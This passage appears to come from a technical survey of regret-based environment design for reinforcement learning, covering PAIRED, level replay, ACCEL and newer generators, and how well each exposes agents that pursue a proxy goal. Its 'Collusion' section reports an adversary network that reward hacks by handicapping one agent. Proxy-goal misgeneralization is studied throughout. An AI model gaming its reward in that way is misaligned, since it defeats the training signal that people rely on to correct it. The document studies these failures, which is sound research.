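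The maze reward in the paper's experiments doesn't meet the theorem's requirement on scores. Reaching the goal almost immediately earns nearly 1 and reaching it on the last step earns 0.1, so successes differ by up to 0.9, while the slowest success scores only 0.1 more than a failure. A minimax regret policy could therefore fail in a maze that takes nearly all the allowed steps. Reducing the speed penalty from 0.9 to below 0.5 would meet the requirement and still reward the adversary more for easier mazes. The theorem also requires one policy that solves every solvable maze in time, which may not exist for agents that see only a small part of the grid.

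### The original experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization, which placed the start, goal and walls at random, and with an adversary that built mazes as PAIRED's did but was rewarded when the protagonist's returns were low. They also tested populations of such adversaries and agents to approximate an earlier method called POET. Routes to the goal grew steadily longer only in PAIRED's mazes, and its agents learned to solve longer mazes than the other agents did.

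They then tested the agents in human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. Each method had five training runs, with ten attempts per run in each maze. Agents from all the methods coped with the simplest tests, but the gap between methods widened as the mazes got harder. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts (40%), compared with 10% for the return-minimizing adversary and none for domain randomization. In another, called Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 9 of 50 (18%), and agents from the other two methods never succeeded. The experimenters had used a different labyrinth and a different maze to choose their training settings.

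Later results were less favourable. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, retrained PAIRED and used test mazes with the same names. Agents trained with a budget of 25 walls solved Labyrinth in 27% of attempts and never solved Maze. With up to 60 walls, they solved Labyrinth in 46% of attempts and Maze in 1%. This wasn't an exact replication, because the agents had a wider field of view, among other differences, but it suggests that the original success in Maze was fragile.

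The 2020 paper also tested a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. The adversary applied extra torque to its joints, with a limit that rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's strength over 300 rounds of training. At the 100% limit, the return-minimizing adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and the resulting policy performed better when the experimenters changed the robot's mass and friction.

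All these experiments tested capability. In the mazes, the goal could be anywhere and no landmark reliably indicated its location, so the results don't show whether PAIRED would correct a mouse that seeks the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test PAIRED in their experiments on proxy goals, but they suggest using a separate policy network to estimate the best return, as PAIRED does.

### An antagonist with the same weakness

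The regret estimate is accurate only if the antagonist performs close to optimally. If the best route in a maze gives a reward of 0.9 and both agents get 0.3, the true regret is 0.6 but the estimate is 0. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, point out that PAIRED then only teaches the protagonist to match the antagonist. If the antagonist stops improving, the adversary cannot push the protagonist further.

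A shared proxy has the same effect and is harder to notice, because the antagonist may navigate very well. The two agents start from different random settings, but they typically have the same kind of network and train on the same levels. If the cheese is in the corner in nearly all of those levels, both agents will probably learn to go to the corner for the same reason. Using the antagonist's best attempt offers some protection, since one accidental run to the cheese is enough to give the adversary a positive score. But such accidents become rarer as the antagonist's behaviour becomes less random.

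Gur and colleagues, who were training agents to fill in forms and book flights on simulated websites, tried to solve the weak-antagonist problem with a variant called Flexible PAIRED. It has no fixed antagonist. Whichever agent scores higher on a website takes that role, and with R₁ and R₂ as the two returns, the estimate becomes:

max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂)/2 = |R₁ − R₂|/2

The adversary now earns reward for any difference in the two agents' performance, whichever agent is ahead. Combined with a change that adjusted the adversary's reward for complexity, this clearly outperformed the original PAIRED on unfamiliar websites and reached success rates above 80% on some tasks.

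In mazes, by contrast, Dennis and colleagues had found that a flexible version and one that compared the best member of a population with the population's average both did worse than the original. Agents trained with these versions could still solve hard mazes that agents trained with domain randomization could not. They suggest that the adversary cannot coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing, which breaks the condition in their equilibrium theorem.

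Flexible PAIRED doesn't solve the shared-proxy problem either, because the difference in return between two corner-seeking mice is still zero. A larger population would be more likely to include a mouse that goes to the cheese, but these experiments didn't involve a proxy goal.

### One reward for a whole maze

Even with a good antagonist, the adversary has a hard learning problem. It makes 52 choices to build a maze and then receives a single reward, which doesn't show which choices mattered. Both agents are also learning, so the same maze can earn a different reward later in training. Mediratta and colleagues identify these problems, along with the very large number of possible mazes, as major reasons PAIRED performs worse in practice than its theory suggests.

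A small change in how the adversary builds can make this much worse. In one version, Dennis and colleagues had it go through all 169 cells in order and choose whether to put a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing in each. Agents trained this way solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the usual version. This is probably because an untrained adversary making these choices at random mostly produces impossible mazes. Both agents score 0 in an impossible maze, so the adversary isn't rewarded for building one, but it also gets no indication of which wall to remove.

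Gur and colleagues describe a similar problem with a shopping page where only one of many buttons is correct. Both agents nearly always fail, so their scores barely differ. The researchers address this by penalizing the adversary for adding complexity when the agents can't complete the task and rewarding it for doing so when they can.

An adversary can also settle on too few designs. Mediratta and colleagues found that the entropy of its choices, a measure of their variety, often collapsed before training ended. In their mazes, the adversary then built levels with fewer and fewer walls. With a proxy, the same collapse could lead the adversary to stop moving the cheese before either mouse has learned to follow it.

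In a car-racing game, the adversary designed tracks by placing 12 control points. It soon found tracks on which the antagonist did well and the protagonist did badly. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler, but the gap between the agents remained, so the adversary kept earning reward for them. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round simple circular tracks that the antagonist drove easily, even though both agents had used the same algorithm and training data. The high estimated regret correctly reflected the protagonist's failure, but training on those tracks didn't fix it.

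### Collusion

The estimate can also be high when the protagonist has no particular weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes an attempt by Dennis and colleagues to use PAIRED on a simulated robot. The adversary could change the resistance of the robot's joints while an agent was controlling it. It seemed to detect which agent was in control, then applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, and training failed.

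The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the agents apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which one was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognize.

Because the forces were part of the level, the two agents were effectively playing different levels, and the difference between their scores no longer measured the protagonist's regret. The adversary, which is supposed to expose the protagonist's faults, was itself reward hacking. Its reward was an estimate of regret, and it learned to increase this proxy without finding levels where the protagonist had more to learn.

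If the antagonist is weak, the search can miss a level that separates the proxy from the true goal. Collusion produces false alarms, because the highest-scoring levels are then ones where the protagonist has been handicapped, and a designer who inspected them could easily mistake the handicap for a flaw in the protagonist's goal.

Preventing the adversary and antagonist from cooperating would be an awkward solution, because the minimax regret proof depends on their cooperation. Giving the protagonist and antagonist exactly the same level is safer. The mazes do this because the adversary finishes building before either agent moves. In the published hopping-robot experiment, the adversary observed only the time step, and both agents received the same torques.

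Other adversary rewards have similar weaknesses. *AutoDIME* (2022), a study of automatic environment design for multiple agents, reports that in many earlier schemes the adversary's reward can fail to track the learner's progress. For example, a designer might reward the adversary whenever the learner's score falls within a range meant to indicate moderate difficulty. If the highest possible score varies between environments, the adversary can pick one where even a perfect score falls within that range, and keep earning reward after the learner has nothing left to learn.

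### Repairs and what they recovered

Mediratta and colleagues tested two main fixes. An *entropy bonus* gives the adversary and both agents extra reward for keeping their choices varied, which counteracts the collapse into a few designs. *Behavioural cloning* trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's choices, so it can learn from an agent that already succeeds. In a two-way version, the two agents imitate each other.

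They tested the racing agents on 20 tracks based on Formula 1 circuits, with ten training runs per method, and the maze agents on 12 layouts, with five training runs. The last row of the table gives results for existing methods that store and replay levels without an antagonist.

| Method | Racing, average score | Mazes solved, trained with 25 walls | Mazes solved, trained with 0–60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
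| Original PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| One-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| Entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Replay method | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The entropy bonus is the most reliable fix, since it at least roughly doubled performance in every column. Much of PAIRED's poor results therefore seem to come from an adversary that stopped exploring, not from using a second agent. Cloning was less consistent. It helped considerably in racing, where the protagonist had fallen far behind, but used alone it sometimes made the maze results worse.

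Mediratta and colleagues conclude that the repaired PAIRED matches or exceeds the best existing methods. It clearly does so in racing, but its averages in mazes are slightly lower. The results behind the 52% average varied so much between training runs that the gap to 61% could be chance, and the replay method in that column had 400 million steps of experience, compared with 250 million for PAIRED. But the best combination of repairs differed between columns, so a designer with a new task wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

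Cloning also carries a risk that these tests couldn't reveal. Imitation should help the protagonist learn to go to the cheese if the antagonist already does. But if both go to the corner, imitation makes them even less likely to start behaving differently, and PAIRED can detect a proxy only when they do. An entropy bonus seems safer in this respect because it keeps the adversary trying new positions for the cheese, which makes it more likely that one of the mice will come across it.

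In another experiment, Mediratta and colleagues kept the second agent but replaced the learned builder with random edits to stored mazes. The resulting agents solved 50% of the test mazes, or 36% with the flexible choice of antagonist. ACCEL, which makes similar edits but scores each maze by a single agent's prediction errors, reached 61%. They take this as a sign that scoring levels by a single agent's errors selects better training levels than scoring them by the difference between two agents.

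## Prioritized level replay and ACCEL: storing and editing the levels that go worst

The replay methods that slightly outperformed the repaired PAIRED in mazes have no antagonist and no trained builder. A simple program generates random levels, the learner plays them, and the highest-scoring ones go into a *level buffer* for training. The adversary is only a filter that selects these levels, so when the learner changes, it just has to rank them again rather than learn to build different ones, as PAIRED's builder must.

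### Training only on stored levels

*Prioritized level replay* began in 2021 as a way for agents to learn faster from randomly generated levels. In its original form, the learner trained on every level it played, new or stored. Later that year, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, proposed a robust version that trains only on stored levels. One round works like this:

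1. The program decides at random, with a fixed probability, whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. If it tries a new level, the policy plays it and the program scores the result, but the policy doesn't learn from the attempt. If the score is high enough, the level goes into the buffer and the lowest-scoring level drops out.
3. If it replays a level, the policy plays it and learns from the attempt, and the program updates the level's score.

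Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, set out the usual rule for drawing a stored level:

P(level i) = (1 − τ) × (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β) + τ × (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

Here rank_i is the level's place in the buffer by score, c is the number of draws so far, and C_i is the value of c when level i was last drawn. A smaller β favours the top ranks more strongly. With three levels, β = 1 and τ = 0, the top level is drawn 55% of the time and the others 27% and 18%. Because only ranks count, a top-ranked maze with a regret of 1 gets the same share whether the second-ranked maze has a regret of 0.99 or 0.01. Raising τ favours levels that haven't been drawn for a while, which is useful because a stored score describes the policy as it was when it last played the level.

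Jiang and colleagues justify not training on new levels by modelling training as a game with two teachers. One chooses a share p of the training levels to maximize regret, and the other supplies the rest at random. At a Nash equilibrium, the policy's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 2B(1 − p), where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training levels are random, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. If a tenth are random, it is 0.2. It falls to 0 only when none are random. Jiang and colleagues also show that for every p there are environments where the excess comes within a constant factor of this bound.

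A small example shows how training on random levels can raise worst-case regret. Suppose a mouse reaches a junction and can't see which side the cheese is on. In 99% of random mazes, the cheese is on the left. If an adversary chose every training maze, the mouse would do best to go left half the time, which gives a regret of 0.5 on either side. Now suppose 70% of the training mazes are random. Even if the adversary puts the cheese on the right in all the others, the cheese is on the left in 69.3% of the total (0.7 × 0.99). The mouse then does best by always going left, and its regret rises to 1 when the cheese is on the right.

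A mouse that sees the whole maze faces no such conflict, so training on some random levels would do it no harm at an exact equilibrium. But real training doesn't reach one, and if the cheese is in the corner of nearly every random maze, nearly every update on those mazes again rewards going to the corner.

The guarantee also weakens if the buffer lacks the levels with the highest regret. Even so, the robust version trained better agents than the original in both mazes and car racing. Jiang and colleagues also combined replay with PAIRED's builder. The two agents play newly built levels only to score them, and train on stored ones. Because both teachers then maximize regret, the equilibrium guarantee also holds for this combination.

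### Editing the stored levels

Random generation rarely produces a useful level when the level space is large, and replay can't improve the useful ones. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds an editing step. ACCEL makes a few random changes to levels the learner has just replayed, such as adding or removing walls in a maze or moving the goal. The learner plays the edited level without training on it, and the level joins the buffer if its score is high enough. ACCEL can edit it again in later rounds, so the changes accumulate. ACCEL's mazes started as empty rooms and soon had more walls and longer routes than those of the other methods.

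In random mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than the training mazes, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for robust replay, and the other methods failed. Many of the successful agents followed the left-hand wall. On a simulated two-legged walker, ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times the figure for replay. It also generated terrain about as hard as POET's, using less than 0.5% of POET's training steps. When Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL's components separately, editing helped in both settings, while starting from simple levels mattered more for the walker than for the mazes.

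ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes a level's regret only a little. For a mouse that has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese, this assumption fails when an edit separates the two. A maze with cheese in the corner that the mouse solves perfectly has a regret of 0. If an edit moves the cheese off the mouse's route, the regret may jump to nearly 1. High regret therefore doesn't indicate which levels are one edit away from exposing the proxy, and the perfectly solved maze probably won't be in the buffer to be edited. ACCEL has to find the failure by editing a maze that is in the buffer for another reason, such as the mouse still getting lost in it.

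The assumption becomes reasonable again once the search has found one maze with moved cheese. The mouse usually fails just as badly after a wall or two changes, so editing that maze can produce many more that penalize the proxy. However, the available edits must include moving the cheese.

### Scoring a level without knowing the best return

All of this depends on the score. *Exact regret* requires the best possible return, which a solver (a program that works out the best course of action) can calculate for a small maze. Most environments have no solver. PAIRED substitutes a second agent's return, while replay methods rely on the learner's own history. The most direct estimate uses the best run so far:

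sampled regret = highest return ever seen in the level − policy's current average return

Jiang and colleagues use a variant called *maximum Monte Carlo*. It replaces the current return with the prediction of the value network, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. With R_max as the highest return seen in the level and V(s_t) as the prediction at step t of a run of T steps, the score is:

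(1/T) × Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

Their other score, *positive value loss*, doesn't need a record of past runs. At each step, the prediction error is the reward received plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The score adds up the errors from each step onwards, with less weight on later ones, replaces negative totals with 0, and averages:

(1/T) × Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k)

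The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. The score is high when a run goes better than the value network predicted, which suggests that the policy could do better than it usually does. The original version of prioritized replay also counted errors in the other direction, but Jiang and colleagues dropped these because counting them can favour policies with erratic results.

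Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, gave up on estimating regret and turned to *learnability*. If the policy succeeds in a level with probability p, then:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

They think of p as the chance of getting a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The product p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time.

### A mouse that fails every time

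Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, with no discounting, and the program runs the policy 20 times in each of five mazes. The table uses the observed success rate in each maze as the policy's average return there.

| Maze | Successes in 20 runs | Exact regret | Sampled regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese moved, mouse goes to the corner | 0 | about 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese moved, one lucky success | 1 | about 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
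| Hard maze, half mastered | 10 | about 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Easy maze, nearly mastered | 19 | about 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse always fails in the first maze, yet the sampled regret is 0 because the highest return ever seen is 0. Neither sampled regret nor learnability distinguishes this maze from one where the cheese is walled off. The search can therefore miss a learner that consistently follows its proxy, and it becomes more likely to do so as the learner becomes more consistent.

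A single lucky success raises the sampled regret of the maze with the moved cheese from 0 to 0.95, which moves that maze to the top of the buffer. Its learnability rises only to 0.0475, well below that of the half-mastered maze and level with that of the nearly mastered one, so a search by learnability would still give it low priority.

The more often the mouse strays, the sooner it is likely to find the cheese by chance. If it reaches the cheese in one run out of a hundred, 20 runs have about an 18% chance of including a success. If it does so in one run out of a thousand, the chance is about 2%, and it falls further as training makes the policy less random. A record of past runs helps if the mouse reached the cheese early in training, when it still wandered a lot, but only if the maze has stayed in the buffer since.

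With discounting, the regret estimate can be far too low even when the mouse reaches the cheese by luck. In the earlier maze with cheese 5 steps away and γ = 0.9, the best return is 0.656. If the mouse gets there on step 21, the highest return seen is only 0.122. With one success in 20, the sampled regret is then about 0.12, although the exact regret is about 0.65.

Scores that use a value network can do even worse, because that network may have learned the proxy too. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent's predictions peaked at the final wall whether or not a coin was there. Suppose the mouse's value network predicts a return of 1 all the way to the corner, then drops to 0 when the mouse finds no cheese. The only prediction error is −1, so every total is negative and the positive value loss is 0. The maximum Monte Carlo score is about −1, because the highest return is 0 and the prediction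 is 1. This is lower than the score of an unsolvable maze where the network correctly predicts 0. After a lucky success, the highest return becomes 1, but the score only rises to about 0 if the network keeps predicting 1.

### What the scores track in practice

Rutherford and colleagues checked the two value-based scores against success rates. They trained a simulated robot to steer to a goal using distance sensors, then collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The maximum Monte Carlo score did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered ranked alongside the useful ones. As a result, the robot spent much of its replay training on levels where it had little left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that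 the value network predicts poorly because the robot sees little of its surroundings.

*Sampling for Learnability* usually starts by running the policy in 5,000 random levels and keeping the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the policy for 50 rounds on an even mix of these and new random levels before selecting again.

They generated 10,000 solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on each level, and picked the agent's worst levels. They then ran the agent on those levels again, so that bad luck in the first runs wouldn't count against it. Agents trained on learnable levels did better on their worst levels than agents trained by replay or ACCEL, both with the robot and in standard mazes. In the single-robot task, the only method that matched them on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test set used a score of 1 − p and sampled only solvable levels, which makes the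 score close to exact regret. Without the solvability check, the same score did badly because impossible levels filled the training set.

This supports the theory behind regret and suggests that the problem lies in the estimates. It is weak evidence that selecting levels by learnability would expose a proxy, because these tasks weren't designed to make any landmark a reliable stand-in for the goal. The robot's failures were mostly partial, and selecting by learnability is a good way to find those.

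The test procedure would detect a corner-seeking mouse much more readily than the training score would. The test includes only solvable levels, so ten failures in ten runs count as the worst possible result rather than evidence that the maze is impossible. If the cheese has moved in one random maze in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten such mazes, and they would rank at or near the bottom. A designer who can check solvability could inspect the lowest-ranked mazes even if the training method never prioritized them.

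### Steering a generator towards regret

If separating levels are rare, a random generator wastes most of its output. In *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024), Chung, Lee and colleagues replaced the random generator with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. They first trained the model on 10 million random mazes. During the agent's training, a second network, the environment critic, predicts the range of returns the agent might get in a level. The regret estimate is the average of the best few predicted returns minus the average of all of them. At each step from noise to maze, the program adjusts the level slightly to raise this estimate.

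In the ideal case, the probability of generating a level θ is proportional to:

(probability of θ in the random data) × exp(ω × regret of θ)

where ω sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the cheese has moved in one random maze in a thousand, and the regret is 1 in those mazes and 0 in the rest. With ω = 7, each maze with moved cheese becomes about 1,100 times as likely relative to the others, and together they make up about 52% of the output. Guidance only reweights the random data, though, so it doesn't extend the level space.

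A regret estimate that relies on the critic can also miss consistent failure. If the agent has earned 0 in every maze with moved cheese, the critic learns to predict 0 there. The best predicted returns then equal the average, so the regret estimate is 0 and doesn't steer the generator towards those mazes.

On 12 test mazes, agents trained with the guided generator solved 85%, compared with 72% for ACCEL. Agents trained without guidance solved 63%, similar to domain randomization. But ACCEL uses many of its environment steps to score new levels, so it made fewer policy updates in the same number of steps. When Chung and colleagues halved the guided generator's steps to match ACCEL's number of updates, it also reached 72%. Its advantage in mazes is therefore mostly that it needs fewer environment steps. On the two-legged walker, it still beat robust replay with half the steps. Chung and colleagues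 acknowledge that training may not converge and that nobody has a tight bound on the error in the regret estimate.

### Building the level while the agent explores it

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, returned to a trained builder and addressed a problem with PAIRED's adversary, which gets a single reward for a whole maze. Their builder, DEGen, starts with an empty level and, as the agent moves, fills in only the areas that come into view. Each piece can then earn a reward based on what happened to the agent around that time, and the builder makes no choices about areas the agent never sees.

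The mazes could contain a locked door and a key. In most random mazes, the agent can reach the goal without opening the door, and only a small share require the key. An agent that ignores keys therefore does well on average, much like the corner-seeking mouse, though here the harder mazes also demand a new skill.

Mead and colleagues argue that existing scores overlook such mazes because they reward surprising success, while a hard maze usually brings disappointment. Their score, *maximised negative advantage*, measures the disappointment. For n steps from step t, it compares the best prospect along the way with where the agent ended up:

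G_t(n) = max over j from 0 to n of [rewards in the first j steps + γ^j V(s_{t+j})] − [rewards in all n steps + γ^n V(s_{t+n})]

Suppose the value network predicts 0.2 at the start, 0.8 after one step and 0.1 after two, with no reward and no discounting. The highest prediction was 0.8 and the last was 0.1, so the gap is 0.7. The full score averages these gaps over different values of n and over the whole run.

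The corner-seeking mouse's maze scores 0 here too, because the final formula multiplies the score by 0 if the agent has never solved the level, and the mouse had 0 successes in 20 runs. Mead and colleagues added this rule because an overoptimistic value network would otherwise produce high scores for unsolvable levels. Once the mouse has solved the maze at least once, the gap can count, and it looks well suited to this case. If the value network predicts 1 on the way to the corner and 0 on arrival, the gap is 1, whereas positive value loss discards the same error.

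In ordinary 13-by-13 mazes, DEGen did about as well as the best replay methods and far better than a trained builder that completed each maze in advance. In mazes with keys, DEGen did best, and replay with the new score was next best. Replay with either of the older value-based scores did extremely poorly, and Sampling for Learnability also did poorly. When the training mazes grew to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, every method got worse, but DEGen's lead over replay and ACCEL widened.

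DEGen can reach combinations that a random generator could produce in principle but would almost never hit in practice. This matters more as levels grow. Training takes about four times as long as with replay. The method also requires knowing which parameters affect what the agent currently sees, which is simple on a grid but much harder in a 3D game or with a real robot.

### Varying the task as well as the layout

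In the methods described so far, the goal is the same in every level, though its position may vary. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATLAS, a method that also searches over tasks. ATLAS pairs a grid of rooms and objects with a task, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. It represents the task as a small diagram of stages. The agent receives this diagram as input and gets a reward for reaching the last stage.

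When a program draws tasks and layouts separately, most pairs are impossible, because the task may mention an object that isn't in the layout. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost no problems in the tests. Agents trained by applying replay or ACCEL to the pairs did much better. Those trained with ACCEL learned faster early on and did better on the worst problems, but they finished level with the replay agents on the hand-designed tests.

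Some of the edits use the agent's partial progress. If it reaches the ball but not the red square, the program can create a simpler problem that ends at the ball, or a new one that starts from there. The simpler problem must be solvable, since the agent has just solved it. The wider space also allows the search to keep a layout fixed and change the instruction. An agent that has learned to visit the ball whatever the instruction would then fail, which would expose the proxy as long as the search has some sign that the new task is solvable.

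### Levels written as code

A maze editor can change only the settings its designer provided, while a language model that writes levels as programs can also change the rules. In Dreaming in Code, the model writes Python programs for Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat in randomly generated worlds. Each program can set the starting world and equipment, the rules for damage or for unlocking new floors, and a goal composed of the game's existing achievements.

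The language model receives a description of an earlier level and the agent's success rates, and writes a variation of that level. The agent must already succeed at the earlier level at least half the time, and all existing variations of it must still be too hard, with success rates below 25%. A short trial run filters out programs that crash. The agent then trains on a mixture of new levels, stored levels drawn by learnability, and the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the training.

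Agents trained this way had an average return of 48.55 in the ordinary game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training without a curriculum. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which agents trained with the other methods never did. Most of the improvement came from letting the model change the world. When Mitsides and colleagues let it choose only the goals, the average return fell to 42.82, and when they withheld the earlier level and the success rates, it fell to 41.12. The replay methods in the comparison could choose only among random terrain layouts, so the result reflects a richer set of possible levels as well as a better way of searching them.

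One difficulty they ran into closely resembles the case of the mouse that always fails. Craftax gives easy rewards for collecting resources and eating, and the agent tended to pursue these and ignore the goal of the generated level. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels where the agent was pursuing other rewards. They solved this by adding a bonus for completing the goal, set to at least twice the agent's recent return in the ordinary game. This made a low success rate informative again, but it worked by making the intended goal more rewarding than the alternatives, whereas the mouse's only reward is already the cheese.

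The selection also favours levels where the agent sometimes succeeds. A separating level where the agent always fails ranks last on learnability, and the model can't use it as a starting point for others. Learnability also keeps selecting levels whose outcome is pure chance, because their success rate stays near 50% even though there is nothing to learn. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also tracking whether the success rate is changing.

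*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write both the levels and the policies as code, for mazes, a 2D navigation game and a driving simulator. In each round, the model proposes several new levels and the program keeps the one with the lowest success rate. Searching for low returns usually leads to impossible levels, but here the model has to build levels from helper functions that are meant to keep them feasible. If every level is solvable and success is all or nothing, the level with the lowest success rate also has the highest regret. A level that the policy failed every time would then get the highest possible score. Consistent failure would therefore stand out more here than with the other generators described, but only as far as the feasibility checks can be trusted.

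COvolve also addresses forgetting. A new policy written for the latest level often did worse in earlier ones, so the program keeps all the old policies and draws one at random for each episode. It sets the probabilities to maximize the average result on whichever stored level goes worst. In a simulated town that wasn't part of training, this mixture succeeded in 71% of drives, compared with 62% for the latest policy alone and 13% when every policy was equally likely to be drawn. With only two training runs, the gap between 71% and 62% is at most weak evidence that the mixture is better. In three unfamiliar mazes, the mixture and the latest policy both succeeded every time, but these mazes were easier than the training ones.

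A language model that writes levels as code can vary things that nobody thought to make adjustable. An assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic could in principle encounter a simulated pandemic if a language model wrote one. The simulator's engine is still fixed in both systems, and Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that their model can reconfigure the world but can't invent new mechanics from scratch. The search is also limited to what the language model generates, so a proxy could survive because the model, like the designer, always puts the cheese in the corner.

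## Experiments in mazes where the proxy is known

Most tests of replay and ACCEL described so far had no planted proxy, so they can't show whether a search for high regret would find one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze, each with a proxy they chose in advance. This let them control how often the training mazes separated the proxy from the true goal, and count how often each adversary picked mazes that separated them.

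### Three mazes and three proxies

| Environment | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Usual training maze | Distinguishing maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random cell |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed separately |
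| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Every maze is a 13-by-13 grid where each cell has a 25% chance of holding a wall. The mouse sees the whole maze and has 128 steps. Reaching the cheese or opening a chest earns one point, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so even cheese 40 steps away is worth 0.96.

In the corner maze, a mouse that visits the corner first can still go back for the cheese, but in the dish maze the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the dish or the cheese. The mouse's input in the dish maze is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing, with one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish grid because they wanted a clear case of goal misgeneralization, and nothing else in the usual training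 mazes would make the dish a more likely target than the cheese.

Opening a chest uses up a key, and keys earn no reward by themselves. When there are three keys and ten chests, a mouse whose goal is to collect every key behaves much like one whose goal is only to open chests. With ten keys and three chests, it wastes time gathering keys it can't use. The two kinds of maze are harder to separate here, since even a mouse whose goal is only to open chests may do well to pick up a second key on the way to the first chest. Reaching a chest 40 steps late reduces its reward by only about 4%, so most of the reward lost by collecting too many keys is probably lost when the mouse runs out of time.

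### The training runs

Each training distribution mixed the usual mazes with distinguishing ones, whose share ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with robust prioritized replay and ACCEL, and ran the latter two with both sampled and exact regret. To calculate exact regret, a solver found the shortest path in the cheese mazes and compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each layout in the keys mazes.

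Training lasted 200 million steps in the cheese mazes and 400 million in the keys mazes. The program ran 256 mazes in parallel for 128 steps between updates. If every update under domain randomization used a fresh batch, 200 million steps covered about 1.56 million mazes. About 15,600 of those were distinguishing at a share of 1%, and about 16 were at the lowest share.

All the methods updated the policy on the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods also used steps to score mazes. Based on their settings, the regret-based methods played about three times as many steps in total, and their runs took roughly twice as long. A designer with a fixed budget might therefore prefer to train longer with domain randomization, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested separately.

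After training, they measured the average return on 256 distinguishing mazes. A low return could mean that the mouse had failed to learn the task, so they also ran two checks. First, they tested the mice in the usual kind of maze. All did well except those trained entirely on mazes with ten keys and three chests, which had never seen a maze with few keys. Second, they scored the mice on the proxy goal in the distinguishing mazes, and those with low returns scored highly. In the keys mazes, where the proxy is harder to score, they instead measured how many keys the mouse carried on average, since more than three are useless when there are only three chests.

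### How rare the distinguishing mazes could be

With domain randomization, the mice in the corner and keys environments followed the proxy until about 10% of training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough to stop them from following it. The CoinRun agents had largely recovered at 2%, so no single percentage works as a general rule.

The regret-based methods usually worked with much rarer mazes. In the corner environment, both replay and ACCEL generalized correctly at 1% with either kind of regret, and some combinations did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret generalized correctly in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. The other three combinations each failed below some positive share, and replay with sampled regret was generally the least robust.

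These judgements are based on average return. A perfect score is impossible because some test mazes are unsolvable, so the practical maximum was the score of mice trained only on distinguishing mazes.

### Amplification

The regret-based methods did better because they trained on distinguishing mazes more often than those mazes occurred in the underlying distribution. Suppose one random maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner. With batches of 256, such a maze appears about once every four batches, and domain randomization trains on it for one update and then discards it.

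When replay ranks mazes by exact regret, a maze where the mouse ignores the cheese goes near the top of the 4,096-maze buffer, so the mouse can train on it many times. Unsolvable mazes quickly drop out of the buffer.

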